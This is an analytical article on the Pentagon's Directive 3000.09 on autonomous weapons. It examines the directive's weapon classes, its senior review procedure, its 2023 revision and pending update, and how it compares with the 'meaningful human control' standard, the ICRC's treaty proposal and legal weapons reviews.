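# Is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons a sound model for international rules?

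## What the directive requires and how a weapon gets approved

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", governs how the US military develops, buys and uses weapons that can find and attack targets on their own. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the original in November 2012. It was the first US policy on the subject, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Kathleen Hicks, a later Deputy Secretary, replaced it in January 2023 with the latest publicly known version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

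The directive is an internal order that binds the Pentagon's offices, armed services and commands, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It sorts weapons by how autonomous they are and sets design and testing requirements for all of them. Some also need the approval of three senior officials, but the directive does not ban any weapon.

States have spent more than a decade discussing international rules for autonomous weapons, mostly in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts that they still disagree about what the term covers. The Pentagon's directive at least has definitions and a procedure. Whether other states could adopt all or part of it depends first on which weapons the procedure covers.

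### Three classes of weapon

The directive's glossary defines an *autonomous weapon system* as a weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by its operator ("engage" means attack). An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon that an operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is meant to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

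The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to search for, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer themselves to the target in the last stage of flight, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The class also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on only after launch. Nobody can be certain what will be in view when such a missile's seeker switches on, so the directive relies on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is there.

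The directive's glossary gives a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels as examples of a "specific target group". It expressly excludes a general class or type of target, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft".

The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select targets unaided, but as semi-autonomous if the military *intends* it to attack only what an operator has selected, so some weapons could meet both descriptions. Just Security gives the example of the US company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission under supervision. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each attack, so the military can treat the drone as semi-autonomous. An outsider could not tell from the hardware how the military intends to use it. Analysts still argue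 over whether the Turkish Kargu-2 drones that Libyan government forces sent against retreating rivals chose their own targets, and the manufacturer disputes that they did. Relying on intent is awkward for an international rule, because one state would have to take another's word for how it meant to use a weapon.

### What applies to every weapon, and what the directive leaves out

Some requirements apply to all three classes, including weapons that skip senior review. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard whose meaning is disputed. Weapons must go through realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. They must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or prompt an operator for more input. Operators need an interface they can understand, with clear ways to switch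 functions on and off. Lawyers must check each weapon against domestic and international law, in particular the law of war.

The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (such as by laser or wire), mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that are not weapons. Mines stand out on this list because the victim sets them off, with no operator involved. Other rules cover mines, but a state that copied only this directive would have no rules on them.

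The exclusion of systems that are not weapons may come to matter more. Software that recommends targets to a commander seems to fall outside the directive because it doesn't fire anything, even if the commander relies on it heavily. A Just Security article discusses a related case, "agentic warfare", a term from the company Scale AI for AI systems that plan and carry out actions in several steps alongside human staff. It is unclear how these systems would fit into the Pentagon's classes. The article urges the department to settle this in its next revision, since autonomy may increasingly lie in the network around a weapon rather than in the weapon itself.

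### The senior review, step by step

The service or agency that wants a weapon starts by working out whether it needs senior review at all. Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only "materiel" (equipment, as opposed to people) as targets;
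- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against materiel.

The directive requires the Pentagon's acquisition chief to make programmes document any exemption, once before formal development and again before fielding. A working group of officials from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff will advise on doubtful cases, but only when a service or agency asks. In effect, the organisation that wants the weapon is the first to decide whether senior officials will review it.

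If no exemption applies, the sponsor must get two approvals, starting with a request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. The first approval must come before "formal development", which starts at Milestone B, a fixed decision point in Pentagon purchasing, for a major programme and at the end of preliminary design for a smaller one. Research and early prototypes can go ahead without it. The second must come before "fielding", which the glossary defines as making a weapon available for operational use by any purchasing route. That includes a prototype that troops take into combat, but not tests and exercises.

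Three officials sit at each stage, and the list of things they must verify changes as the weapon matures.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
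| Human judgment | The design has the capabilities that commanders and operators need | Demonstrations have shown that equipment, doctrine and training allow it, along with lawful use |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or breaks off or asks for input | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using it account for this | No separate item |
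| Failures | Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity design minimises them | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in conditions and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and the interface is easy to understand |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | Use will follow the principles |
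| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The list is long, but it doesn't specify how reliable a weapon must be to gain approval. Officials must be satisfied that the weapon minimises failures, which the glossary defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", without giving an error rate. The directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it doesn't state any. Another state that copied the checklist would still have to decide how safe a weapon must be.

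The AI item also takes its content from the Pentagon's 2020 AI Ethical Principles and its 2022 plan for "Responsible AI", so that content can change while the directive stays the same. *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes such a change. A Pentagon strategy issued in January 2026 explained Responsible AI as using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. GAO also found that the office in charge of Responsible AI had problems with staffing and coordination.

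If the officials approve, the programme continues through ordinary purchasing procedures. If they do not, the directive's flow chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." An approval covers only the weapon as reviewed. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can send it back through both stages. Smaller changes may still require more testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives the example of a weapon whose operating state changes through machine learning.

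The one exception is that any of the four officials involved may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency, set an expiry date for the waiver or require anyone to report it. Most militaries would want a clause like this, but in an international rule it would let each state exempt itself in wartime, when the rule matters most.

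### One munition, several answers

A loitering munition is a small flying weapon that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. Suppose an operator selects a tank on a screen and sends the munition after it. The munition may track the tank and steer itself through the final dive, but it is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, so it needs no senior review.

If the operator instead tells the same munition to search a valley and strike any tank of a given model, the munition selects its own targets, because a model of tank is a type of target and not a specific target group. The munition is then autonomous and no exemption applies, so it needs approval twice, even though its warhead and airframe are unchanged. A munition that offers both modes also needs both approvals, even if its operators mostly pick the tanks themselves. According to Just Security, Israel's Harpy drone,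 which has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous in this sense.

A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles, while a sailor watches and can stop it, is also autonomous. It is exempt from senior review because it is supervised, shoots at objects, and protects a crewed vessel from a sudden attack. An autonomous weapon that selects human targets fits none of the exemptions for lethal systems, but the directive does not forbid it, and the three officials may approve it like any other. A semi-autonomous weapon aimed at a person whom an operator has picked needs no senior review.

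The line is harder to draw once the targets move. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt them down one by one. The commander selected a specific group of targets, but the drones would have to judge which tanks had belonged to it. If their attacks broke the law of war, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would bear responsibility.

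The article recommends that the Pentagon specify how tightly bounded a target group must be. It is too cautious on one point, since the glossary already excludes broad classes such as "any armoured vehicle". But it is unclear whether the scattered formation counts as a target group, and the answer determines whether the swarm needs two rounds of senior approval or none.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

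When Hicks announced the 2023 version, she cited dramatic advances in technology as a reason for the update. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled it, also cited department rules, which call for officials to renew, revise or cancel a directive after ten years. He presented the new text largely as a clarification. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 policy, reviewed the new version line by line for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and found the basic approach intact.

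A comparison with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) supports that judgment. The main definitions, the standard of human judgment and the two rounds of approval all carry over to the newer version. The newer version also shortens "human operator" to "operator", which is not cause for alarm because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

Several additions make the policy stricter or at least clearer. Without the new definition of a specific target group, the tank example would have had no firm answer. The additions also include the geographic limit on attacks, the check on risks to non-targets, the explicit rule on new reviews for modified weapons, the working group and all the material on AI.

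Other changes loosen the directive. In 2012 the exemption for defensive weapons covered only the defence of staffed installations and crewed platforms. The 2023 text extends it to networked defences, where the weapon may stand some distance from what it protects, and to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. As militaries buy more drones, the extension to uncrewed vehicles will cover more weapons. The 2012 text also called for testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, while the 2023 text calls for "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording may simply reflect more accurately what testing can establish.

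The 2012 directive also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that a weapon would not start choosing new targets if it lost its communications link. The 2023 version drops this rule. A drone built to pick its own targets when the enemy jams its signal would presumably count as having an autonomous mode, and so need senior review, but the directive no longer plainly prohibits it. Because jamming has become so common, the 2012 wording may be the better starting point for countries drafting their own rules.

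In 2012 the Deputy Secretary could also waive everything in the senior review except the legal review. The 2023 text omits that exception, which leaves room for argument that the 2012 wording did not. The practical effect is probably small, because a separate paragraph requires the services to carry out legal reviews and the waiver does not extend to it. On that reading, the Deputy Secretary can excuse the senior officials from checking that a legal review has taken place, but the services must still conduct one.

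### Where the text stands

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. The memorandum doesn't specify which provisions to change, but it requires the update to fit a broader policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and it criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. Requiring three senior officials to review a weapon twice could easily be described that way. But the same policy calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable, so a faster procedure would not necessarily be less strict.

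The order followed other moves in the same direction. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department in January to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, which implied a reassessment of earlier restraints.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, objected to the pace in a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. His concerns were mostly military. Weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and host countries might respond by closing bases or airspace to US forces, as DefenseScoop reported. An enemy could try to exploit this by tricking a hastily fielded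 weapon into causing such an incident.

No updated directive was publicly known by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have finished one without publicising it, and the memorandum also allows for a classified annex, so the lack of news is weak evidence of what the department has done. Outsiders still have to judge the January 2023 text. The order for yearly reviews also means that states borrowing from the directive would have to specify which year's version they meant.

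Work on the weapons themselves has a firmer timetable. In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the legislation sought for the project, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

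## The human judgment standard and legal weapons reviews

The directive requires every weapon it covers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify which levels are appropriate. The United States gave a fuller account in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks that August.

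### What "appropriate" means

The paper describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term" because no single level of human judgment suits every situation. The right level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare, the setting and even between functions of the same weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. For example, the Phalanx gun, which defends ships against incoming missiles, is much faster and more accurate than a sailor aiming by hand.

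The United States also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator might control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, by reflexively pressing a button to approve each strike the weapon recommends. Automation can take control away from people and still serve their intentions. The United States cites an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

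On this view, people exercise judgment when they decide to use a weapon, and they don't have to steer it afterwards. The Congressional Research Service likewise explains that the standard requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why the military uses a weapon, rather than the manual control that is "often reported".

The commander has to make the legal judgments, and the weapon need not make any. For example, a commander might confine the weapon to an enemy headquarters complex. The United States compares this to shelling an area with artillery. Or engineers might program the weapon to seek radar signals that civilian equipment does not generally emit.

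Pentagon officials have sometimes described a stricter rule than this. In June 2026 a department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That phrase usually means that a human selects the targets, which is true only of semi-autonomous weapons. The directive also permits weapons that select their own targets, and the 2018 paper called this "a deliberate decision". The official may only have meant that a person always decides to launch, but a government that took the statement literally would think the United States had accepted a much tighter limit than it has.

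### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and states prefer a different standard, "meaningful human control". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the phrase to Article 36, a British group named after the treaty provision on legal weapons reviews. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) describes a person who is in the loop but has no meaningful control, because they press a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, with no other information.

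The United States later used almost the same example to show that control without judgment is worth little. The two sides object to the same thing, and they disagree partly about what to call it and partly about how much people should be able to do after launch.

Article 36 (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, set out what the standard would require. The technology must be predictable, reliable and clear enough for its users to understand. Users need accurate information about the objective, the surroundings and the kinds of object that will trigger an attack. They must make their judgment while that information is still accurate, and may need to be able to intervene if the weapon operates for a long time. There must also be a system for holding people accountable, including those who built the weapon or supplied the information.

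The group Article 36 bases its legal argument on international humanitarian law, or the law of war. The law requires people who plan or decide on an "attack" to verify the target, weigh the likely harm to civilians and call the attack off if circumstances change. One attack can include several strikes, but the group argues that it must have limits in time and space. Otherwise a commander could approve a whole campaign with a single legal judgment, and autonomous weapons would make this tempting. The group therefore wants a person to judge each attack, so that a machine cannot move from one to the next on its own.

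The United States replies that people interpret "human control" in too many ways for the term to be useful, and that control systems differ too much between weapons for one standard to fit them all. It also argues that the law concerns the effects of weapons, since existing treaties are meant to protect civilians and control is only a means to that end. Some anti-radar missiles and artillery shells already detect a category of target and steer themselves to it, which can give an army more control over where its strikes land.

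The charge of vagueness applies at least as well to "appropriate". Article 36 (2013) called its own phrase a "placeholder", and in 2016 the group listed "appropriate" among the words that could replace "meaningful", all of them vague until states define the control they require. The argument about effects is better, because a commander with tight control over an inaccurate weapon may kill more civilians than one who launches an accurate autonomous weapon. But the commander has to decide before the effects are known, and needs the predictability and information on Article 36's list to do so.

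### Would either standard tell a commander what is forbidden?

Suppose a commander sends a munition to search for tanks in a valley and can set it to search for 20 minutes or three days. The directive's standard allows three days if the Pentagon considers that level of judgment appropriate. Under Article 36's standard, three days means less control, because civilians may enter the valley or the commander's aims may change. But the group doesn't say how long is too long, and a court applying either standard would have to decide that itself.

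A rule can be useful even if its wording is open-ended. The law of war forbids attacks that would do "excessive" harm to civilians. It gives no figure, but it requires commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm against the anticipated military advantage. The directive's term "appropriate" does not specify what a commander should weigh. "Meaningful human control" is a little better when its elements are specified, because a court could then at least ask what the commander knew about the weapon, the area and the duration.

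The directive's standard is also mainly a rule about design. It requires a weapon to *allow* human judgment, but a commander might launch such a weapon without exercising any. Another provision requires users to take "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, but a court applying it would mostly have to rely on existing law.

The human judgment standard could be made more precise. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), for example, proposed "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its tasks, and the "then" part prescribes one of five levels of shared control between person and machine. This approach is consistent with the US point that context matters, and commanders would know what each context requires. States would still have to agree on which level applies in which context.

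They may be closer to agreeing on the relevant factors. *Areas of Alignment* (2021), a study by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic of proposals that states made in Geneva in 2020, found that supporters of new law named many of the same elements of control, such as whether people can explain how a weapon works. US lawmakers have borrowed the directive's wording without making it clearer. A Senate defence bill in 2026 would have barred the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS reports that the bill did not specify what that judgment would involve.

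### The human rights critique and the US reply

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued its directive two days later, as Duck of Minerva's *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012) noted. A Pentagon working group had already studied the subject, so the directive was probably not a response to the report.

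Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic have since argued in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* that human control would protect human dignity, help armies obey the law and make it easier to hold people accountable. In a joint review of the 2023 directive, they welcomed the new geographic limit on attacks but objected that the Pentagon had still not defined an appropriate level of judgment or specified who would decide it. They also noticed that the department had deleted several references to "control". An official told them the change was for technical accuracy, because the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment.

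They also object more broadly that the United States has only a policy when it needs a law. The directive binds only the Pentagon, so it does not cover the CIA, the police or border forces. It allows sales of autonomous weapons abroad under existing export procedures, after which the United States loses exclusive control over them. It does not prohibit any weapon, even one that targets people. The limited scope would be a serious gap in an international rule, because a state could comply in its armed forces and still give the same drones to its police.

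On accountability, the United States says that machines are not "intervening moral agents" and that people remain responsible for the weapons they use. This is correct but incomplete, because being responsible for a weapon does not make someone guilty of a crime. If a commander follows the training and launches an approved weapon that unexpectedly kills civilians, a prosecutor may struggle to show that anyone intended the deaths or recklessly ignored the risk.

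The United States also argues that automation can save civilian lives. In a March 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it said that automated targeting can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". The United States (2019) added that such technology could help investigators examine possible violations and record where unexploded munitions lie.

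The argument is strongest for weapons that attack missiles and radars, which have distinctive signatures. It is weaker for weapons that must tell a fighter from a civilian. Better accuracy would also not answer the objection about dignity, which applies even when the machine picks a lawful target.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, has called for binding rules since 2021. In ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it proposes to ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. It would also ban those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would have to:

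- attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars;
- stay within limits on time, area and number of attacks;
- operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- let a person supervise them, intervene and switch them off as far as feasible, or else destroy or disable themselves.

These limits follow from how the weapons work. Users do not know exactly what will trigger a strike, or when, so they have to be satisfied beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful. The ICRC argues that this is realistic only if the possibilities are few. A tank remains a military target wherever it goes, but a civilian truck that carries soldiers to the front may be carrying refugees an hour later.

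The ICRC also notes that militaries typically use today's autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and almost always under supervision. Its proposal would therefore restrict future weapons more than current ones. The exception is mines, which the ICRC counts as rudimentary autonomous weapons but the directive excludes.

The ban on unpredictable weapons is also vague. The ICRC lists weapons with machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable, but it asks users to predict effects only with "a reasonable degree of certainty". Engineers could train software to recognise tanks and then stop it from learning before anyone used it. It is unclear how well a user would have to understand that software to meet that standard. The limits on targets and civilian presence are easier to apply.

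The proposal's latest form dates from August 2026. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised a Geneva draft that required "human judgement and control" and backed this requirement with specific measures. The phrase joins the two rival standards. But the draft contained no ban on targeting people and had lost an earlier restriction to military objectives by nature, both of which the ICRC wanted added. The ICRC still considered the draft good enough to start treaty negotiations. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that states put off those negotiations in November by agreeing to keep talking until 2028.

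### A drone that selects people

Suppose an army sends a drone over a line of trenches to find and attack anyone carrying a rifle during the next hour. No operator picks the individual targets.

Under the directive, the drone would need both rounds of senior approval, but the officials could grant them. Under the ICRC's proposal, it would be illegal however well it performed. The August wording would ban weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as any whose target profile represents people. This ban would not cover a drone that attacked tanks, even though tanks have crews.

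The ICRC bases the ban partly on how hard it is to recognise people whom the law protects. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look much like one preparing to shoot. A wounded soldier may lie still or gesture incoherently. The United States and Canada treat a white flag as a request to talk, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection if the aim is to help the enemy but not if it is personal gain, and the drone's sensors would detect the same act either way. An army that used many drones unable to recognise surrender might also break the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

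A defender of the drone could use the US comparison with artillery. Shells do not recognise surrender either, yet an army may lawfully shell an enemy trench. A drone confined to that trench, with no civilians nearby, might kill fewer people who were no longer fighting than shelling would. This is a good argument against the claim that every such drone would be unlawful. The ICRC's claim is slightly weaker. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such a drone would not pose a significant risk of violations.

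But a gunner aims at a position, while the drone selects individuals and may target a soldier who is trying to surrender. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds that do not depend on error rates. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert as saying that these weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

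A court could apply the ban more easily than the directive's standard. Judges would have to establish what the drone was built or used to attack, which is a question of fact, although they might need the army's software and mission records. Applying the directive's standard, they would have to decide whether the human judgment had been appropriate, and the army could cite its own officials' approval as evidence that it was.

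### Are legal weapons reviews enough?

Some states would rather rely on the reviews that existing law requires. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons anyway.

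The United States argues that technology changes too quickly for new international standards, which might soon be obsolete. It says a weapon that would be indiscriminate if built today might, with later technology, spare more civilians than the alternatives. It therefore wants states to share their methods and review weapons early, guided by the basic principles of the law of war. Several other governments said at the Geneva talks in 2015 that they too favoured sharing procedures and perhaps developing common standards. The ICRC accepts part of this case, since it thinks a rigorous review should already lead a state to adopt many of the limits the ICRC proposes.

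However, few states seem to conduct such reviews. *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Article 36, 2016) counted fewer than thirty with known procedures, though the number may have risen in the decade since. States need not publish their reviews, and no international body checks them. Only some reviewers consider human rights law. The known teams consist largely of lawyers, who may lack the expertise to assess complex software.

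The group also found little evidence that reviews had ever stopped a state from adopting a problematic weapon. A state that rejected a weapon in secret would leave no public trace, so this finding is weaker than it sounds. The same secrecy prevents any state from showing others that its reviews work.

Software makes weapons reviews harder. Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, and an artillery shell's design stays the same after the review. An update to an autonomous weapon can change which objects it attacks, and a weapon that keeps learning may change even without an update. Surroundings also matter, since a weapon that reliably finds warships at sea may confuse military trucks with civilian ones near a town. The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again whenever a change affects how it selects or attacks targets. If engineers update the software every week, someone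 has to decide which updates require a new review.

Other states could borrow from the directive's approach to weapons reviews. It explicitly requires new reviews for substantially modified weapons, while the protocol's Article 36 does not mention modifications. Reviewers can also limit a weapon's approval to certain conditions, such as open sea, which partly addresses the dependence on context.

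Even with a better procedure, reviewers would have no common test to apply because, as Article 36 argues, states have not agreed on how much human control the law requires. Two competent teams could examine the trench drone and reach opposite conclusions. In its 2016 paper on human control, the group adds that whatever test reviewers use could loosen. If militaries come to treat a day of strikes across a province as one "attack", a weapon that carries out such an attack will pass a review it would have failed before.

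The US argument about obsolescence is persuasive for technical matters such as test methods, which engineers will keep improving. It is less persuasive for a ban on targeting people, because that rule refers to the target and would mean the same thing whatever sensors the weapon carried. The drawback is that if machines became better than frightened soldiers at recognising surrender, the ban would keep armies from using them. States would have to decide whether to accept that drawback, and one defence ministry cannot make that decision for them through its own legal review.

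Weapons reviews would still be useful under a treaty, and they could be improved by borrowing from other fields. The group Article 36 and the Harvard clinic studied the rules for medicines, pesticides and nuclear power. They found that weapons reviews could benefit from several phases of analysis, fresh reviews when evidence of harm appears, independent enforcement and some publication of results. The directive already requires more than one phase of review, but the Pentagon enforces it internally and does not have to publish the results.

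## Whether the directive restrains what the US military does

The directive does not ban any weapon, and the Pentagon enforces it on itself. It could still hold the military back if senior officials refused to approve some weapons, or if programme managers avoided designs that would need that approval. People have disagreed since 2013 about whether it does.

### Moratorium or green light

In April 2013 Human Rights Watch said the original directive was in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons. The 2012 text required senior review for all but a few autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch saw this review as a way to waive a general prohibition on the weapons it covered. The group called the moratorium temporary because the directive would lapse after ten years unless the Pentagon renewed it, and it wanted a permanent ban.

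Mark Gubrud, a physicist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, read the same text as permission. That September, he argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a weapon without an exemption needed only signatures, which officials who wanted the weapon could provide. On this reading, the directive encouraged the armed services and their contractors to invest in such weapons.

The wording supports Gubrud's view, because the directive explains how to get approval for an activity that a moratorium would suspend. After ten years, the Pentagon renewed the policy with wider exemptions and still no ban. But approval also requires officials who are willing to sign, and we can't tell from the text whether they are.

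The Pentagon and many analysts accept neither label. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports, and that officials have said the country may have to develop them if its competitors do. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2023 that the directive exists so that the department can field such weapons safely and lawfully "if" it needs them. This is the most accurate description of the text, but it does not cover how strict officials are in practice.

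### The record of reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for any that did.

Even if nobody used the waiver, the absence of reviews is hard to interpret. Programme managers may have avoided autonomous designs because they didn't want three senior officials to review them, in which case the directive worked much as Human Rights Watch hoped. Or the technology may not have been ready, and the directive made no difference.

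The Pentagon became less forthcoming after the 2023 reissue. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that officials repeatedly declined that year to say whether any weapon had gone through the review process. One senior specialist said in August that the department had "started" the process under the new text, but that the details were classified. That may mean at least one weapon was under review.

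No approval, refusal or waiver has become publicly known since then. As of July 2026, Just Security had found no reports of US forces fielding an offensive fully autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon has not directly denied fielding one. Some projects could eventually produce such a weapon, such as Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

Congress has arranged to learn more than the public does, through three successive defence acts:

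- The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defense secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and to explain it.
- The 2025 act requires a yearly report to those committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- The 2026 act requires notice of any waiver within 30 days. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the notice must describe the weapon, give the reason and say how long the waiver should last. The act also adds legal reviews to the subject matter of the yearly report.

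The waiver notice fills a gap in the directive. The 2024 rule also applies to the update President Trump ordered in June 2026. If the Pentagon finished that update by the September deadline, it should have notified the committees by early October, even if it told no one else.

Outsiders can't tell from the public record whether the senior review restrains the military. The record would look the same if officials had rejected half the weapons they reviewed, approved all of them, or never met. It also doesn't show how often a service decided on its own that a weapon was exempt. The Pentagon has good reason to hide what a particular weapon can do, but a yearly count of approvals and refusals would reveal much less. Without that count, a government thinking of copying the review can study its procedure but can't tell how often it blocks a weapon.

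### Buying drones by the thousand

In August 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator, a programme to keep pace with China by fielding thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the programme would probably force hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy, including on weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a full count of what it delivered.

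Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. That is correct under the directive's definitions, since neither an unarmed scout drone nor one that strikes a target picked by an operator counts as an autonomous weapon. The military could therefore have bought thousands of drones without holding any reviews. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether any fully autonomous weapon was under assessment.

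The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since replaced Replicator. The group started in late 2025 with $225 million, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Pentagon then requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027, about 240 times as much. In his June letter, Gallego asked whether the group had any staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm.

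The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to speed things up further. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a purchasing model that links troops with entrepreneurs in fast cycles and moves decisions and money closer to frontline units.

Formally, none of this avoids the senior review, since the directive counts a weapon as fielded whichever way the military buys it. But substantial changes to a weapon can require a new review. A unit that rewrote its drones' software every month would have to wait for senior officials repeatedly or take the much easier route of classifying most of its changes as minor.

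### What GAO found about AI guidelines

The best public evidence on whether Pentagon projects follow written AI policy comes from an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office. The report examined the department's wider Responsible AI guidelines and did not test compliance with the directive. The guidelines and the directive are connected because the directive's senior review requires weapons that use AI to follow the principles on which the guidelines are based.

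GAO surveyed an official in each of ten parts of the department about one AI project. The projects included tools for identifying targets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the basic tenets of the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

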